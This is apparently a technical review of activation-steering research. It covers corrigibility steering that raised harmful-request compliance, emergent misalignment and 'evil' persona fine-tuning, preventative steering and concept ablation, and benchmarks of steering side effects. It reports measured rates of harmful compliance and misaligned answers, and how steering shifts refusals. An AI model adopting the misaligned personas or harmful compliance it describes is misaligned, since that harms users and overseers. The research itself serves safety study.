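The first loss directly penalises a model that does not respond to steering, so STR does not rely on the target prompts being far from the protected ones. The second is the KTS objective, and the third serves the same purpose as the unsteered batches. After training, the engineer freezes the transcoder, discards the temporary vector and fits a new one by any method.

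Yu and colleagues steered towards corrigibility, which they measured as the probability a model gives to the corrigible one of two answers. The side effect was compliance with harmful requests. The protected prompts came from one safety benchmark, and the 1,073 test requests came from three others. The table shows the corrigibility score followed by the attack success rate, both in per cent, for a difference-in-means vector.

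| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsteered | 77.1 / 11.4 | 76.7 / 17.2 | 73.2 / 10.9 |
| Original, steered | 80.3 / 45.9 | 83.2 / 25.8 | 81.5 / 32.8 |
| STR, unsteered | 78.5 / 10.9 | 79.3 / 16.3 | 78.2 / 11.1 |
| STR, steered | 79.5 / 14.5 | 82.2 / 14.4 | 84.1 / 12.3 |

STR removed most of the rise in harmful compliance on the Gemma models and all of it on Llama, and the steered models were about as corrigible as before or more so. Corrigibility scores were especially close on Gemma-3-4B with a vector that Yu and colleagues optimised for the target alone, at 79.7 on the original model and 79.6 with STR, while attack success fell from 42.5% to 14.4%.

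However, some of the target effect is now in the weights. With steering off, the STR models are 1.4 to 5.0 points more corrigible than the originals, although the third loss was supposed to prevent that. Turning steering on adds 1.0, 3.0 and 5.9 points to the three STR models, compared with 3.2, 6.4 and 8.3 points to the originals, so STR has made the models less responsive to the vector despite the loss meant to keep them responsive. To restore the original behaviour, an engineer would have to remove the transcoder as well as the vector.

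Yu and colleagues also tried OPIUM, which leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the vector for both the target and safety. On the original Llama model, it kept attack success at 17.4%, close to the unsteered rate. On Gemma-3-4B, attack success was still 38.9%, but it fell to 13.8% when they fitted OPIUM's vector on the STR version of that model. So in some models, retraining a layer can remove damage that optimising the vector this way does not. They used only one steering strength in all these runs, so there are no trade-off curves, and they did not measure fluency or knowledge.

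The training method behind KTS also works for the errors that SAEs introduce. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's approximation of them worsens the model's predictions. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) trained a low-rank update to bring the predictions back to the original model's, again by minimising KL divergence. The update closed 30% to 55% of the gap in cross-entropy on Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, with larger improvements on larger models. Training took 15 million tokens of text. An SAE is not supposed to change the output, so this training could not remove a useful effect, as it could with steering. The results suggest that the method scales to larger models, but they do not test whether steering would still work in those models after training.

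### Building steering into pretraining

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model from scratch to work with a steering signal, and the model learns what the signal means from the text itself. KTS instead teaches an already trained model to ignore steering on ordinary text.

One method splits each training document into segments and uses an SAE to find which features are active in each one. A separate network, the encoder, receives a list of some features that are present in the next segment and some that are absent, drawn from a vocabulary of 844 feature groups. The language model reads the encoder's output while it predicts the segment. The list contains information about the segment that the earlier text lacks, so the model learns to rely on it to lower its prediction loss. The text does not feed back into the encoder, so a user's prompt cannot directly change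 the encoder's output. When nobody is steering, the model predicts the next segment's features and feeds those to itself.

An engineer steers Castillo and colleagues' model by editing the list. Their 3-billion-parameter model could be steered more strongly than comparable open models could with prompting or activation steering, and they report that it stayed fluent. Its steering was only competitive with that of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a stronger model trained on more than 20 times as much text, but was much harder for an adversarial prompt to override. A 400-million-parameter version also beat an ordinary model of the same size and training recipe on both steering and robustness, and this comparison is better evidence that the separate channel is responsible. The method requires pretraining a new model, so it can't be applied to an existing one.

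## Steering during fine-tuning instead of at use

Engineers often steer against a trait that a model picked up during fine-tuning. Training a model further on a company's own data can teach it habits that nobody intended. In the best-known example, called emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws leads a model to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites a harmful-answer rate of roughly 20% for GPT-4o.

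In preventative steering, the engineer adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it before anyone uses the model. The engineer could instead subtract the vector at use, but it would then be active on every prompt and bring its side effects with it. KTS also fine-tunes on steered activations, but it prepares the model for a vector that the engineer will keep using.

### Why adding a trait keeps it out of the weights

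The method has three steps:

1. Make a difference-in-means vector v from the model's answers to a set of questions, given once under instructions to show the trait and once under instructions to show its opposite. A judge first discards answers that did not follow the instruction.
2. Fine-tune on the real training data as usual, but with αv added at the chosen layer, on every token. The vector stays fixed and only the weights change.
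3. Delete the vector.

Suppose one number in the activation measures flattery. It starts at 0, and the training answers are most probable when it is 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 3. If the engineer adds a steering vector that contributes 2 during training, the weights only need to produce 1, and the number stays at 1 after the vector is removed. If the vector contributes 4, the weights learn to produce −1, and the finished model flatters less than it did before training. Subtracting 2 during training would make the model flatter more than ordinary fine-tuning does, because the weights would learn to produce 5.

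Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, and about 24% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they steered away from the misaligned direction during training, the figure rose to about 50%. Steering with random directions of the same size left it at or below 24%, and the result held over three training seeds.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) examines how steering affects Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it is fine-tuned on answers written in an "evil" persona. For each activation, the paper compares the direction in which training would move it with the vector for evil. Without steering, the average cosine similarity was 0.012, so training was strengthening the trait. With the vector added at strength 2, it was −0.021, so training was weakening the trait. After training, with the vector removed, the model's activations lay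 7.0 units further from the evil direction than the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had moved them 5.7 units towards it.

According to a common explanation, the vector makes the training answers less surprising, so the weights have less to learn. That holds only for weak steering. For a vector added at every token t, the training loss L changes with α at the rate

dL/dα = Σ (∇L at token t) · v

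The loss is lowest where this sum is zero. Below that strength, training still strengthens the trait. Above it, the vector supplies more of the trait than the data contain, so the loss rises and training shifts the weights away from the trait. Grant and colleagues found the lowest loss at a strength of 0.75, but protection kept improving at much higher strengths. On a scale of 0 to 100, the finished model scored 63.3 for evil at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9, compared with about 92 without steering.

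The reversed gradient is only part of the mechanism. Grant and colleagues repeated preventative steering while deleting the part of the gradient that lies along the vector. The evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the score of 90 for a model trained for the same time without steering.

### Learning new facts

The method's developers compared preventative steering with steering at use when fine-tuning was meant to teach new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. The model's earlier training supports neither new true facts nor invented ones, so learning to state the new facts can also make it more likely to make things up.

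They measured accuracy on the new facts, accuracy on MMLU, and a hallucination score from 0 to 100, based on a judge's ratings of made-up content in 200 answers. The model answered 6% of the fact questions correctly before fine-tuning and 93% afterwards; it could guess some of the answers without training. The hallucination score also rose, from a baseline of about 20. They then tried a range of strengths for both methods, adding or subtracting the hallucination vector at every layer.

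Subtracting the vector at use brought hallucination back to its baseline at a strength of 2, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering reached the same baseline at a strength of 1.25 and left accuracy at 79%. Preventative steering preserved 73 of the 87 points of accuracy that fine-tuning had added, and steering at use preserved 31. Steering at use also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering hardly changed it.

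Losses from preventative steering are harder to reverse. A model steered at use still has the facts in its weights, so the engineer can recover them by turning the vector down. With preventative steering, the model never learned the facts behind the 14 points it lost, so getting them back requires another round of fine-tuning.

### Steering on harmless data

An engineer rarely knows in advance whether a dataset will teach an unwanted trait, so the method may run on data that needs no correction. The developers tested this on the same model with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They used three medical datasets: one of mistaken answers that cause unwanted traits, one of correct answers, and one of answers the model had written itself.

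Neither harmless dataset caused any of the traits without steering. Adding the evil vector changed nothing, since the evil score was already near zero. The other two vectors lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their starting levels to about zero, and MMLU accuracy barely changed. As in the flattery example, the weights overshot because they learned to counteract a vector when the data did not push the model toward the trait.

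Grant and colleagues found the same in a model that was already evil before preventative steering began. Further training on evil data with the vector left the model 61 points less evil than further training without it. Inoculation prompting, which instructs the model in its training prompts to show the trait and drops that instruction at use, made a difference of only 0.7 points.

The overshoot is useful if the trait is always bad. But a model with a hallucination score of zero might also decline questions it could have answered, and the trait scores and a multiple-choice exam might not detect this.

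### How selective the protection is

To measure one kind of side effect directly, Grant and colleagues rewrote every evil training answer in capital letters. A selective method should let the model learn the harmless habit of writing in capitals without learning to be evil.

| Training | Evil score | Text in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Preventative steering, strength 2 | 37.5 | 50.8% |
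| Inoculation prompting, three prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |

Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with adding a few sentences to the prompt. They chose the steering strength so that both methods would lose about the same amount of capitalisation. At that strength, steering removed 59% of the evil trait and 49% of the capitalisation, and the prompt removed slightly more of the trait. At strengths of 3 and above, steering removed nearly all of the trait but also stopped the model from learning the capitalisation.

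The vector for one trait can also affect another. At strength 5, the evil vector reduced the sycophancy a model learned from sycophantic data, lowering its score from 94.1 to 59.2. The sycophancy vector at the same strength had a smaller effect on the evil a model learned from evil data, lowering its score from 91.7 to 81.4. Ong and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they steered at use.

Preventative steering barely reduces some traits. It lowered hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 99.2 to 98.5 on Qwen3-4B, where inoculation prompting brought it down to 56.3. An engineer could have predicted the failure on Qwen3-4B by checking the gradient, which already pointed away from hallucination before any vector was added, so there was nothing to reverse. The same check would have been misleading on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the gradient reversed strongly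 but the protection still failed.

### The effect on refusals

The developers recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU accuracy. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on data that teaches either sycophancy or hallucination. During fine-tuning they added the vector for that trait at one layer, testing 13 strengths from 0 to 3.

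They measured harmful compliance with three benchmarks. HarmBench gives the share of harmful requests that succeed, StrongREJECT scores how useful the harmful answers are, and XSTest includes unsafe prompts alongside its harmless ones. The table shows HarmBench attack success for models fine-tuned on the hallucination data.

| Model | Strength 0 | Strength 3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 39.0 points |
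| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 67.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 84.9 points |

Hallucination, which the vector was meant to reduce, stayed at 70% or more on all three models. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. The vector therefore barely reduced made-up answers but greatly increased refusals. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any one sweep of strengths, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly, so engineers running their usual tests would not have noticed the rise in refusals.

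Tang and colleagues suggest that vectors for traits like these may be partly entangled with refusal. That seems especially likely for hallucination, because the opposite of a made-up answer is often an admission that the model cannot answer, which resembles a refusal. Preventative steering trains the weights to push away from made-up answers, which may also push the model towards declining to answer.

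The vector may also have added less caution than the table suggests. Without steering, Llama models fine-tuned on the hallucination data complied with 61% of HarmBench requests, while those fine-tuned on the sycophancy data complied with 8%. Learning to make things up evidently weakened refusals, and the vector may have mostly prevented that loss. Tang and colleagues did not report attack success for the original models, so the steered models could be as cautious as they were before fine-tuning, or more so. They also counted only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, so their results would not show an increase in refusals of harmless requests, which the rest of XSTest is designed to detect.

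The measured safety gain from the hallucination vector varied across the three benchmarks. The two Qwen models' HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores fell close to zero, but the 7B model still complied with 25–30% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and the 14B model with 37–43%.

Sycophancy steering reduced its own target more and changed refusals much less, in directions that depended on the benchmark:

- On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%.
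- On Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench fell from 20% to 14% and StrongREJECT from 17% to 5%, while XSTest compliance rose slightly.
- On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench ended at 48%, where it had started. StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run without a confidence interval, so the small shifts may be noise. The falls of 39 to 85 points are too large and consistent to be noise, although the exact shape of each curve is uncertain. On Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at strength 2.25, then rose to 22.0% by strength 3.

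### Why the audit cannot rank the two approaches

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the same vectors at use, and the resulting trait scores look much better. They fell below 6% on every model, and coherence stayed above 89% except for hallucination on Llama, where it fell to 40% at the highest strength. But the vectors were subtracted from the original models, which had never seen the fine-tuning data. Those models started with trait scores between 4% and 34%, while the fine-tuned ones started between 89% and 100%. Steering at use was therefore tested on a much easier problem, and the two approaches were not tested on the same problem at any strength.

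They followed earlier practice, because the vectors came from the original models' activations. To compare the two approaches, they would need to subtract the vector from the fine-tuned model at strength 0 and plot the side effects of both against the remaining trait. They also measured only trait scores and coherence for steering at use, not the refusals and MMLU scores that the audit examined.

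The fact-learning experiment did compare preventative steering with subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model, and preventative steering worked clearly better. It also worked against hallucination, where Tang and colleagues and Grant and colleagues had little success with it. The method's developers steered at every layer, whereas the other two groups steered at one. They also trained on true facts, while the other groups trained on made-up answers, which a model can hardly imitate without hallucinating. Either difference could explain the result, and nobody has varied them separately.

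### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Preventative steering supplies the unwanted trait during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) makes the trait unavailable instead, in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally on the data, run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, and take the differences between their activations.
2. Find the main directions in those differences, using either an SAE or principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.
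3. Look at the text on which each direction is most active, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept. A person or a language model can do this.
4. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it while projecting the selected directions out of its activations. Remove the projection before use.

If the columns of a matrix Q are the selected directions, each at length 1 and at right angles to the others, step 4 replaces every activation h at the chosen layers with

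h′ = h − QQᵀh

The projection removes the selected directions from the activations, so later layers receive nothing along them. It also removes them from the gradient passing back to earlier layers, so training does not push those layers to change their output along these directions. The model has to fit the data without using them.

Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT cut emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. The Qwen model's rate was already low without CAFT. When they repeated the standard insecure-code training on it, 6.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned, so a tenfold cut removes about six misaligned answers per hundred coherent ones.

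### Forward edit or gradients

CAFT changes both the activations and the gradients, and its developers later separated the two. Take an activation of (3, 4), an unwanted direction of (1, 0), and suppose that the training signal is (−2, 1) in every case:

| Version | Activation passed forward | Signal passed back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | (3, 4) | (−2, 1) |
| CAFT | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |
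| Forward edit only | (0, 4) | (−2, 1) |
| Gradient edit only | (3, 4) | (0, 1) |

The forward edit alone worked almost as well as CAFT on one of the two models. On the other, it did not reduce misalignment, but the gradient edit alone recovered most of CAFT's effect. The developers do not know what determines which edit matters.

The forward edit steers with a different strength on each token, since it subtracts however much of the unwanted direction the activation contains. If ordinary activations contain a negative amount, setting it to zero moves them towards the unwanted concept, as preventative steering does. The forward edit should then work on models where the starting amount is negative and fail where it is positive. This would explain why the results differed between the two models, but it is a conjecture.

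Grant and colleagues tried something close to the gradient edit, and it failed. They deleted the part of the gradient along the evil vector at every layer, without steering, and the model became about as evil as it did without the edit (89.6 against 90.0). They used a single vector made from persona prompts, while CAFT uses several directions that fine-tuning is known to change, so fine-tuning may have made the model evil through directions their edit didn't cover.

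The training data probably mattered too. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, so it can still fit that data when the malicious route is blocked. It has no such alternative when the training answers urge the user to manipulate a friend. Drake and Eberstadt make a similar argument. They describe adopting a broadly misaligned persona as a shortcut for fitting subtly harmful data, and say that blocking the shortcut works. With openly harmful data, they see the persona as part of the solution, so they expect removing its direction to be counterproductive. Their evidence is the rise from 24% to 50% on bad medical advice. However, they steered away from the direction in that experiment, and a projection like CAFT's could behave differently.

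CAFT also has the practical disadvantage that the engineer must first complete a full round of fine-tuning to find out which directions it changes. Preventative steering can use any vector that produces the trait, even one that the model would not have learned from the fine-tuning data.

### Separating a wanted trait from an unwanted one

A method that prevents learning would do very well on most of these tests. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training on data that shows a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and testing whether each one carried over to other prompts. In one of their nine setups, every training answer was in French and gave reckless advice about extreme sports. The model should learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

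The results are scaled so that 0 is the original model on both traits. For the wanted trait, 1 is a model trained on clean data, and for the unwanted trait, 1 is a model trained on the mixed data without protection. On average across the nine setups, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods. CAFT did worse, and a KL penalty on neutral text did worst, even with its best strength chosen for each setup. The confidence intervals are wide, and the rankings changed a lot between setups.

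They changed how CAFT gets its directions, comparing the original model with one trained only on the unwanted trait instead of one trained on the task data. They argue that this isolates the trait better and is fairer to their own method, which uses the same source. This change could also have missed directions that the task data would have changed. For the four emergent misalignment setups, they tried three vectors for preventative steering and kept the best one, which gave that method some advantage.

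Preventative steering failed in one of three setups where a prompt could not produce the unwanted trait. The trait in that setup was sycophancy, and the model was a base model, which follows instructions unreliably. A vector made from a model's own instructed answers will be poor if the model does not follow the instructions.

Riché and colleagues use inoculation adapters, which replace the vector with a low-rank update to the weights. They first train this update to produce the unwanted trait, then freeze it and attach it while a second update learns the task, and finally discard it. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the wanted ones. A version with gates, which learn when to apply the frozen update, kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted ones more. The intervals are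 wide, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

### Training a vector's effect into the weights

Preventative steering and CAFT keep a trait out of the weights. An engineer who wants the effect of a steering vector can instead train it into the weights, so that the finished model needs no vector. Training might also teach the model when to apply the effect. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) trained in the effect of a vector that makes a reasoning model stop thinking.

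Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, often goes on working after it has reached the answer to a maths problem. They made a difference-in-means vector by subtracting the average activation before the model became confident of the right answer from the average activation after that point. Adding the vector at layer 18 at a strength of 10, meaning 10% of the average activation's length, shortened the median working on 64 problems by 31%, from 4,746 tokens to 3,256, but reduced accuracy from 72% to 56%. At a strength of 25, the median working was 18 tokens long and accuracy was 12%, because the vector makes the model stop whether or not it has an answer.

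Training can teach the model when steering should take effect. For each training problem, Jayabahu and Adeleke cut the working short at various places and made the model answer immediately. They took the earliest place where the answer was right as the point where the model could safely stop. They then trained a low-rank update to layers 0 to 18, with the later layers frozen, so that the activation at layer 18 would match a steered activation from that point on. Training toward the obvious target, a large projection of the activation onto the halt vector, failed. In the strongest version, the model's working got 43% longer and accuracy on the training problems fell from 81% to 57%.

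The projection is a single number, so it places no limit on what happens in the other directions. Jayabahu and Adeleke's successful target specifies the whole activation:

h* = h_base + s · αm · u

Here h_base is the original model's activation at the same token, u is the halt vector scaled to length 1, m is the average length of an activation, and α is the strength as a fraction of m. The schedule for s reaches 1 at the safe stopping point and stays at 1 afterward. The training loss is the squared distance between the model's activation and the target h*, plus the ordinary loss for predicting the text. The target equals the original activation in every direction except u, so moving the activation in those other directions adds to the loss.

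To test whether drift in other directions made the projection target fail, they kept that target and added a penalty on the drift. The penalty resembles the penalties on neutral prompts, but applies to activations instead of predictions. The table gives movement along the halt vector and drift in all other directions, both as multiples of the length of the intended edit.

| Training target | Movement along the vector | Drift | Drift per unit of movement |
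|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.083 | 0.303 | 3.7 |
| Projection only | 0.147 | 0.769 | 5.2 |
| Projection, penalty weight 1 | 0.012 | 0.053 | 4.4 |
| Projection, penalty weight 4 | 0.005 | 0.044 | 9.5 |
| Projection, penalty weight 16 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 50.9 |

The penalty reduced drift by more than 90%, but it reduced the edit by about as much or more. Even the weakest penalty left only 8% of the movement along the vector. Before the experiment, Jayabahu and Adeleke had decided to evaluate a model only if its drift per unit of movement was no higher than that of the whole-activation target, and none qualified. They rightly call the result uninformative, since a model that has hardly changed can't be used to test whether drift was the problem. A weight well below 1 might have worked, but they chose not to look for one after seeing the results. The remaining evidence for the role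 of drift is that, across the models they trained, more drift went with lower accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.80).

The whole-activation target did work. Jayabahu and Adeleke trained the model with it on only 24 problems, at a strength of 25, and tested the model on other problems. Each cell gives the original model's result, then the trained model's.

| Test set | Accuracy | Average tokens of working |
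|---|---|---|
| 100 similar problems | 84.5% / 83.5% | 6,617 / 5,014 |
| AMC | 81.3% / 82.2% | 6,280 / 4,760 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2% / 49.2% | 10,413 / 7,898 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8% / 38.5% | 10,808 / 8,376 |
| MATH500 | 93.4% / 93.0% | 3,101 / 2,495 |

The working got 20–24% shorter with no consistent change in accuracy. Steering at use had shortened it by 31% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. The problem sets and the sizes of the cut differ, but those differences alone can't explain so large a gap in accuracy. The trained model also shortened its working most on the problems where the most could be cut (correlation 0.70), whereas a fixed vector pushes it to stop regardless of the problem. When Jayabahu and Adeleke repeated the training with a random direction of the same size, the working on the AMC problems got 3% longer, so the result depends on the halt vector itself.

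Other ways of shortening the reasoning may work just as well. Jayabahu and Adeleke do not claim to beat a well-tuned length penalty. On AIME 2024, they compared their trained model with DEER, which ends the reasoning when the model seems confident. Both shortened the reasoning by about 25%, with DEER losing 6.7 points of accuracy and the trained model losing 2.0. But DEER's loss amounts to two problems out of 30, each answered once.

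All the tests used maths problems and a single model. The update to layers 0 to 18 is active on every prompt, so it might also shorten or damage the model's reasoning about law or medicine, but no test checked for this.

The effect also shrinks with more training. When Jayabahu and Adeleke trained on 150 problems instead of 24, the working got only 0.2% shorter on the 100 similar problems, because the text-prediction loss, computed on the full-length working, outweighed the target for the activations. They avoided this by training separate updates on 24 problems each and averaging them, which kept the working 24–26% shorter for up to 144 problems.

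## Independent comparisons of steering methods

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against baselines they had set up themselves, which can put the baselines at a disadvantage. For example, CAST scored 0% on maths problems when AlphaSteer's developers ran it. Three groups have compared steering methods without proposing a new one, so they had less reason to favour any one method.

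### How SteerScope measures effect and damage

Yang and colleagues released the broadest of these comparisons, a set of tests called SteerScope, in October 2026. They ran 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, two small chat models from Google. Nineteen of the methods edit activations. The other four are baselines: two use prompts and two fine-tune the weights.

Every method has to bring a given concept into the model's answers. The 500 concepts are descriptions of SAE features. For each one, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one contains the concept. After fitting a method to these pairs, Yang and colleagues had the steered model answer everyday instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer 0 if the concept was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present. The target effect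 is the average score.

Eleven other scores measure side effects. GPT-4o-mini rates two of them on the same answers, again from 0 to 2. They are fluency and instruction relevance, meaning how far the answer still concerns what the user asked. The other nine come from standard benchmarks. They cover knowledge (MMLU), truthfulness, language understanding, maths, strict instruction following, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For each score, Yang and colleagues compute

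loss = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the score

and reverse the sign where a lower score is better. They average each loss over the concepts, then average the eleven losses with equal weight. The result is the composite side-effect score.

Suppose steering lowers fluency from 1.8 to 1.4 and MMLU accuracy from 60% to 55%, and changes nothing else. The two losses are 0.2 and 0.05, and the composite is 0.25 / 11, or about 0.02. Equal weighting can hide severe damage to a single ability. If a model went from solving half of the maths problems to solving none, the composite would rise by only 0.045.

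### Prompting as a baseline

The main baseline is a prompt, which needs no access to activations. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write a short instruction for each concept and put it before the user's question. On both models, any activation method that had a larger target effect than this prompt also had a higher composite side-effect score.

The next table shows some of the results for the 2B model on English instructions. Each figure is the change in score from the unsteered model, averaged over 50 concepts. Scores range from 0 to 2.

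| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of instruction relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

A-PSR learns a steering direction in every layer and a gate that sets the strength for each token from that token's activation. Heyman and Vandeputte designed it to mimic prompting. LoReFT learns a small subspace of the activations, with four dimensions here, and edits the activation only within it. Yang and colleagues applied it at four layers and trained it only on the answers that contain the concept.

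The difference-in-means vector did badly, losing nearly as much relevance and fluency as it gained in concept expression. A-PSR and LoReFT are harder to judge because they gained more concept expression than the prompt did but lost about four times as much relevance. They can't be compared with the prompt at equal concept expression, because a prompt has no strength setting and so gives a single point instead of a trade-off curve. These results don't show how much relevance a prompt would lose if it were forceful enough to gain 1.3 in concept expression.

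The second prompting baseline on the 9B model uses one fixed sentence that tells the model to bring in the concept even where it makes no sense. This prompt raised concept expression by 1.453 and lowered relevance by 0.514, while fluency improved slightly. The steering method A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.410 and lowered relevance by 0.198 and fluency by 0.104. At almost the same concept expression, steering therefore kept answers much more relevant to the question than the fixed prompt did, though they were a little less fluent. The finding in favour of prompting applies to prompts written for each concept, and the fixed sentence did not always do as well.

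On the 2B model, prompting with the fixed sentence produced a gain similar to those of two activation methods, with smaller losses of relevance and fluency. The gain was 0.765 for the sentence, 0.793 for HyperSteer, a trained network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept, and 0.784 for S-PSR, a version of A-PSR that edits only one layer. Relevance fell by 0.304 for the sentence, 0.343 for HyperSteer and 0.592 for S-PSR, and fluency fell by 0.019, 0.156 and 0.377, respectively.

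Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this test because the concepts are unrelated to the instructions, so an answer that includes one will often stray from the question. Steering toward a style or tone, which can fit almost any answer, would probably reduce relevance less.

### How far the result depends on the composite

Yang and colleagues tested whether the outcome depended on weighting the eleven scores equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often another method beat the prompt on both target effect and side effects. This happened in fewer than 0.2% of draws on either model. When they drew weights that put most of the emphasis on a few scores, it happened in 11% of draws on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model. The result is robust, but a prompt that no method beats on both counts may still be the worse choice for someone who needs a stronger effect and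 accepts more side effects.

The choice of scores matters more than their weights. AxBench, an earlier benchmark, rates a method by the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency, which is zero if any of the three is zero. By that measure, A-PSR beat prompting on both models, with gains of 0.95 against 0.84 on the 2B model and 1.18 against 1.03 on the 9B model. It lost its lead only when Yang and colleagues also counted the benchmarks.

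Most of A-PSR's damage lies outside the text that the judge reads. Its composite on the 9B model was 0.12, so its eleven losses add up to about 1.3. If the losses on the 50 concepts are typical of all 500, relevance and fluency account for about 0.15 of that total, and the other nine scores account for the remaining nine tenths. On the 2B model, those nine scores account for about three quarters of the total.

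One reason may be that some of the benchmarks don't require the model to write text. On MMLU, TruthfulQA and a few others, Yang and colleagues compare the scores the model gives to the possible answers. An instruction to mention a concept hardly applies there, whereas a vector still changes the activations that produce the scores. If so, these tests show a real advantage of prompting, since the model can work out when an instruction is irrelevant.

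### Which methods did better

Damage generally rose with target effect for every method with a strength setting, as in the trade-off curves of individual methods. Methods that learn their edit by training had better trade-offs than those that compute it from activation statistics or take it from an SAE. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because training gives feedback on the behaviour an edit produces, while a difference between average activations does not directly limit what else changes.

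Their own figures show that training a steering method does not guarantee a large gain. A linear probe's weights, used as a steering vector, gained only 0.108 on the 2B model, and ODESteer, which follows the gradient of a more flexible classifier, gained 0.041. Both are trained to tell activations apart, without using the text the steered model writes. The methods that did well mostly learn from text. One exception, a vector trained to make the example answers more probable, gained 0.706 on the 2B model but only 0.193 on the 9B model, where it also lost 0.698 in relevance.

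When Yang and colleagues cut the number of examples, difference-in-means vectors kept a fairly large part of their effect, while A-PSR lost more. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR fell behind prompting on the AxBench measure on both models (0.63 against 0.79, and 0.91 against 1.06).

Some methods improved off-target scores when the steering was weak. To see why, Yang and colleagues steered the 2B model in the opposite direction and measured MMLU again. The improvements disappeared or turned into losses, which they take as a sign that the concept and the ability share directions, since a small disturbance that helped for some general reason should have helped both ways. The improvements also mean that side effects need not be smallest when there is no steering, so an engineer who tests only strong settings could miss a range where steering doesn't lower off-target scores.

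Damage also tended to grow in other languages. Yang and colleagues gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, with each method at the strength that had worked best overall on English. They compared the steered answers with unsteered ones in the same language. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect on the 2B model, 11 reduced relevance more than they had in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. The difference-in-means vector increased concept expression about as much as in English (0.309 against 0.314), but its loss of relevance rose from 0.265 to 0.606 and its loss of fluency from 0.260 to 0.578. Prompting reduced relevance by 0.197, up from 0.111 in English. A-PSR's loss of relevance grew by only about a fifth, and its loss of fluency shrank slightly. A strength tuned only on English text could therefore be much too high for users of other languages.

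### Methods that have not faced the test

SteerScope includes few methods designed to limit side effects, among them the gated methods A-PSR and S-PSR, and AUSteer, which edits only a few dimensions. At the strength chosen for it, AUSteer barely reduced relevance or fluency, but it also did not increase concept expression, which changed by −0.008 on the 2B model and −0.009 on the 9B model. This may reflect a poor fit between AUSteer and these concepts as much as a weakness of the method.

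SAE-TS, COAST, SKOP, KTS, AlphaSteer and preventative steering are missing. The test as it stands could not include some of them. It rewards a method for changing the answer to every ordinary instruction, whereas AlphaSteer and KTS aim to leave those answers unchanged, and preventative steering leaves no vector to test. A fair comparison would need a behaviour that should appear only on some prompts. SteeringSafety did cover conditional steering, but only for safety-related behaviours.

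SAE-TS, COAST and SKOP could be run on this test without changing the task. SAE-TS would suit it especially well, because every concept in the test is the description of an SAE feature. Raw SAE features, which SAE-TS improved on in its developers' own tests, gained only 0.158 on the 2B model. Nobody has yet run these methods under the same conditions, so almost all the evidence that they reduce damage comes from the people who proposed them.

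SteerScope also covers only two models from one family, both released in 2024. It edits layer 20 in both models for every method that works at one site. That layer is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but halfway through the 9B model, and the best layer may differ between methods.

### FaithSteer-BENCH

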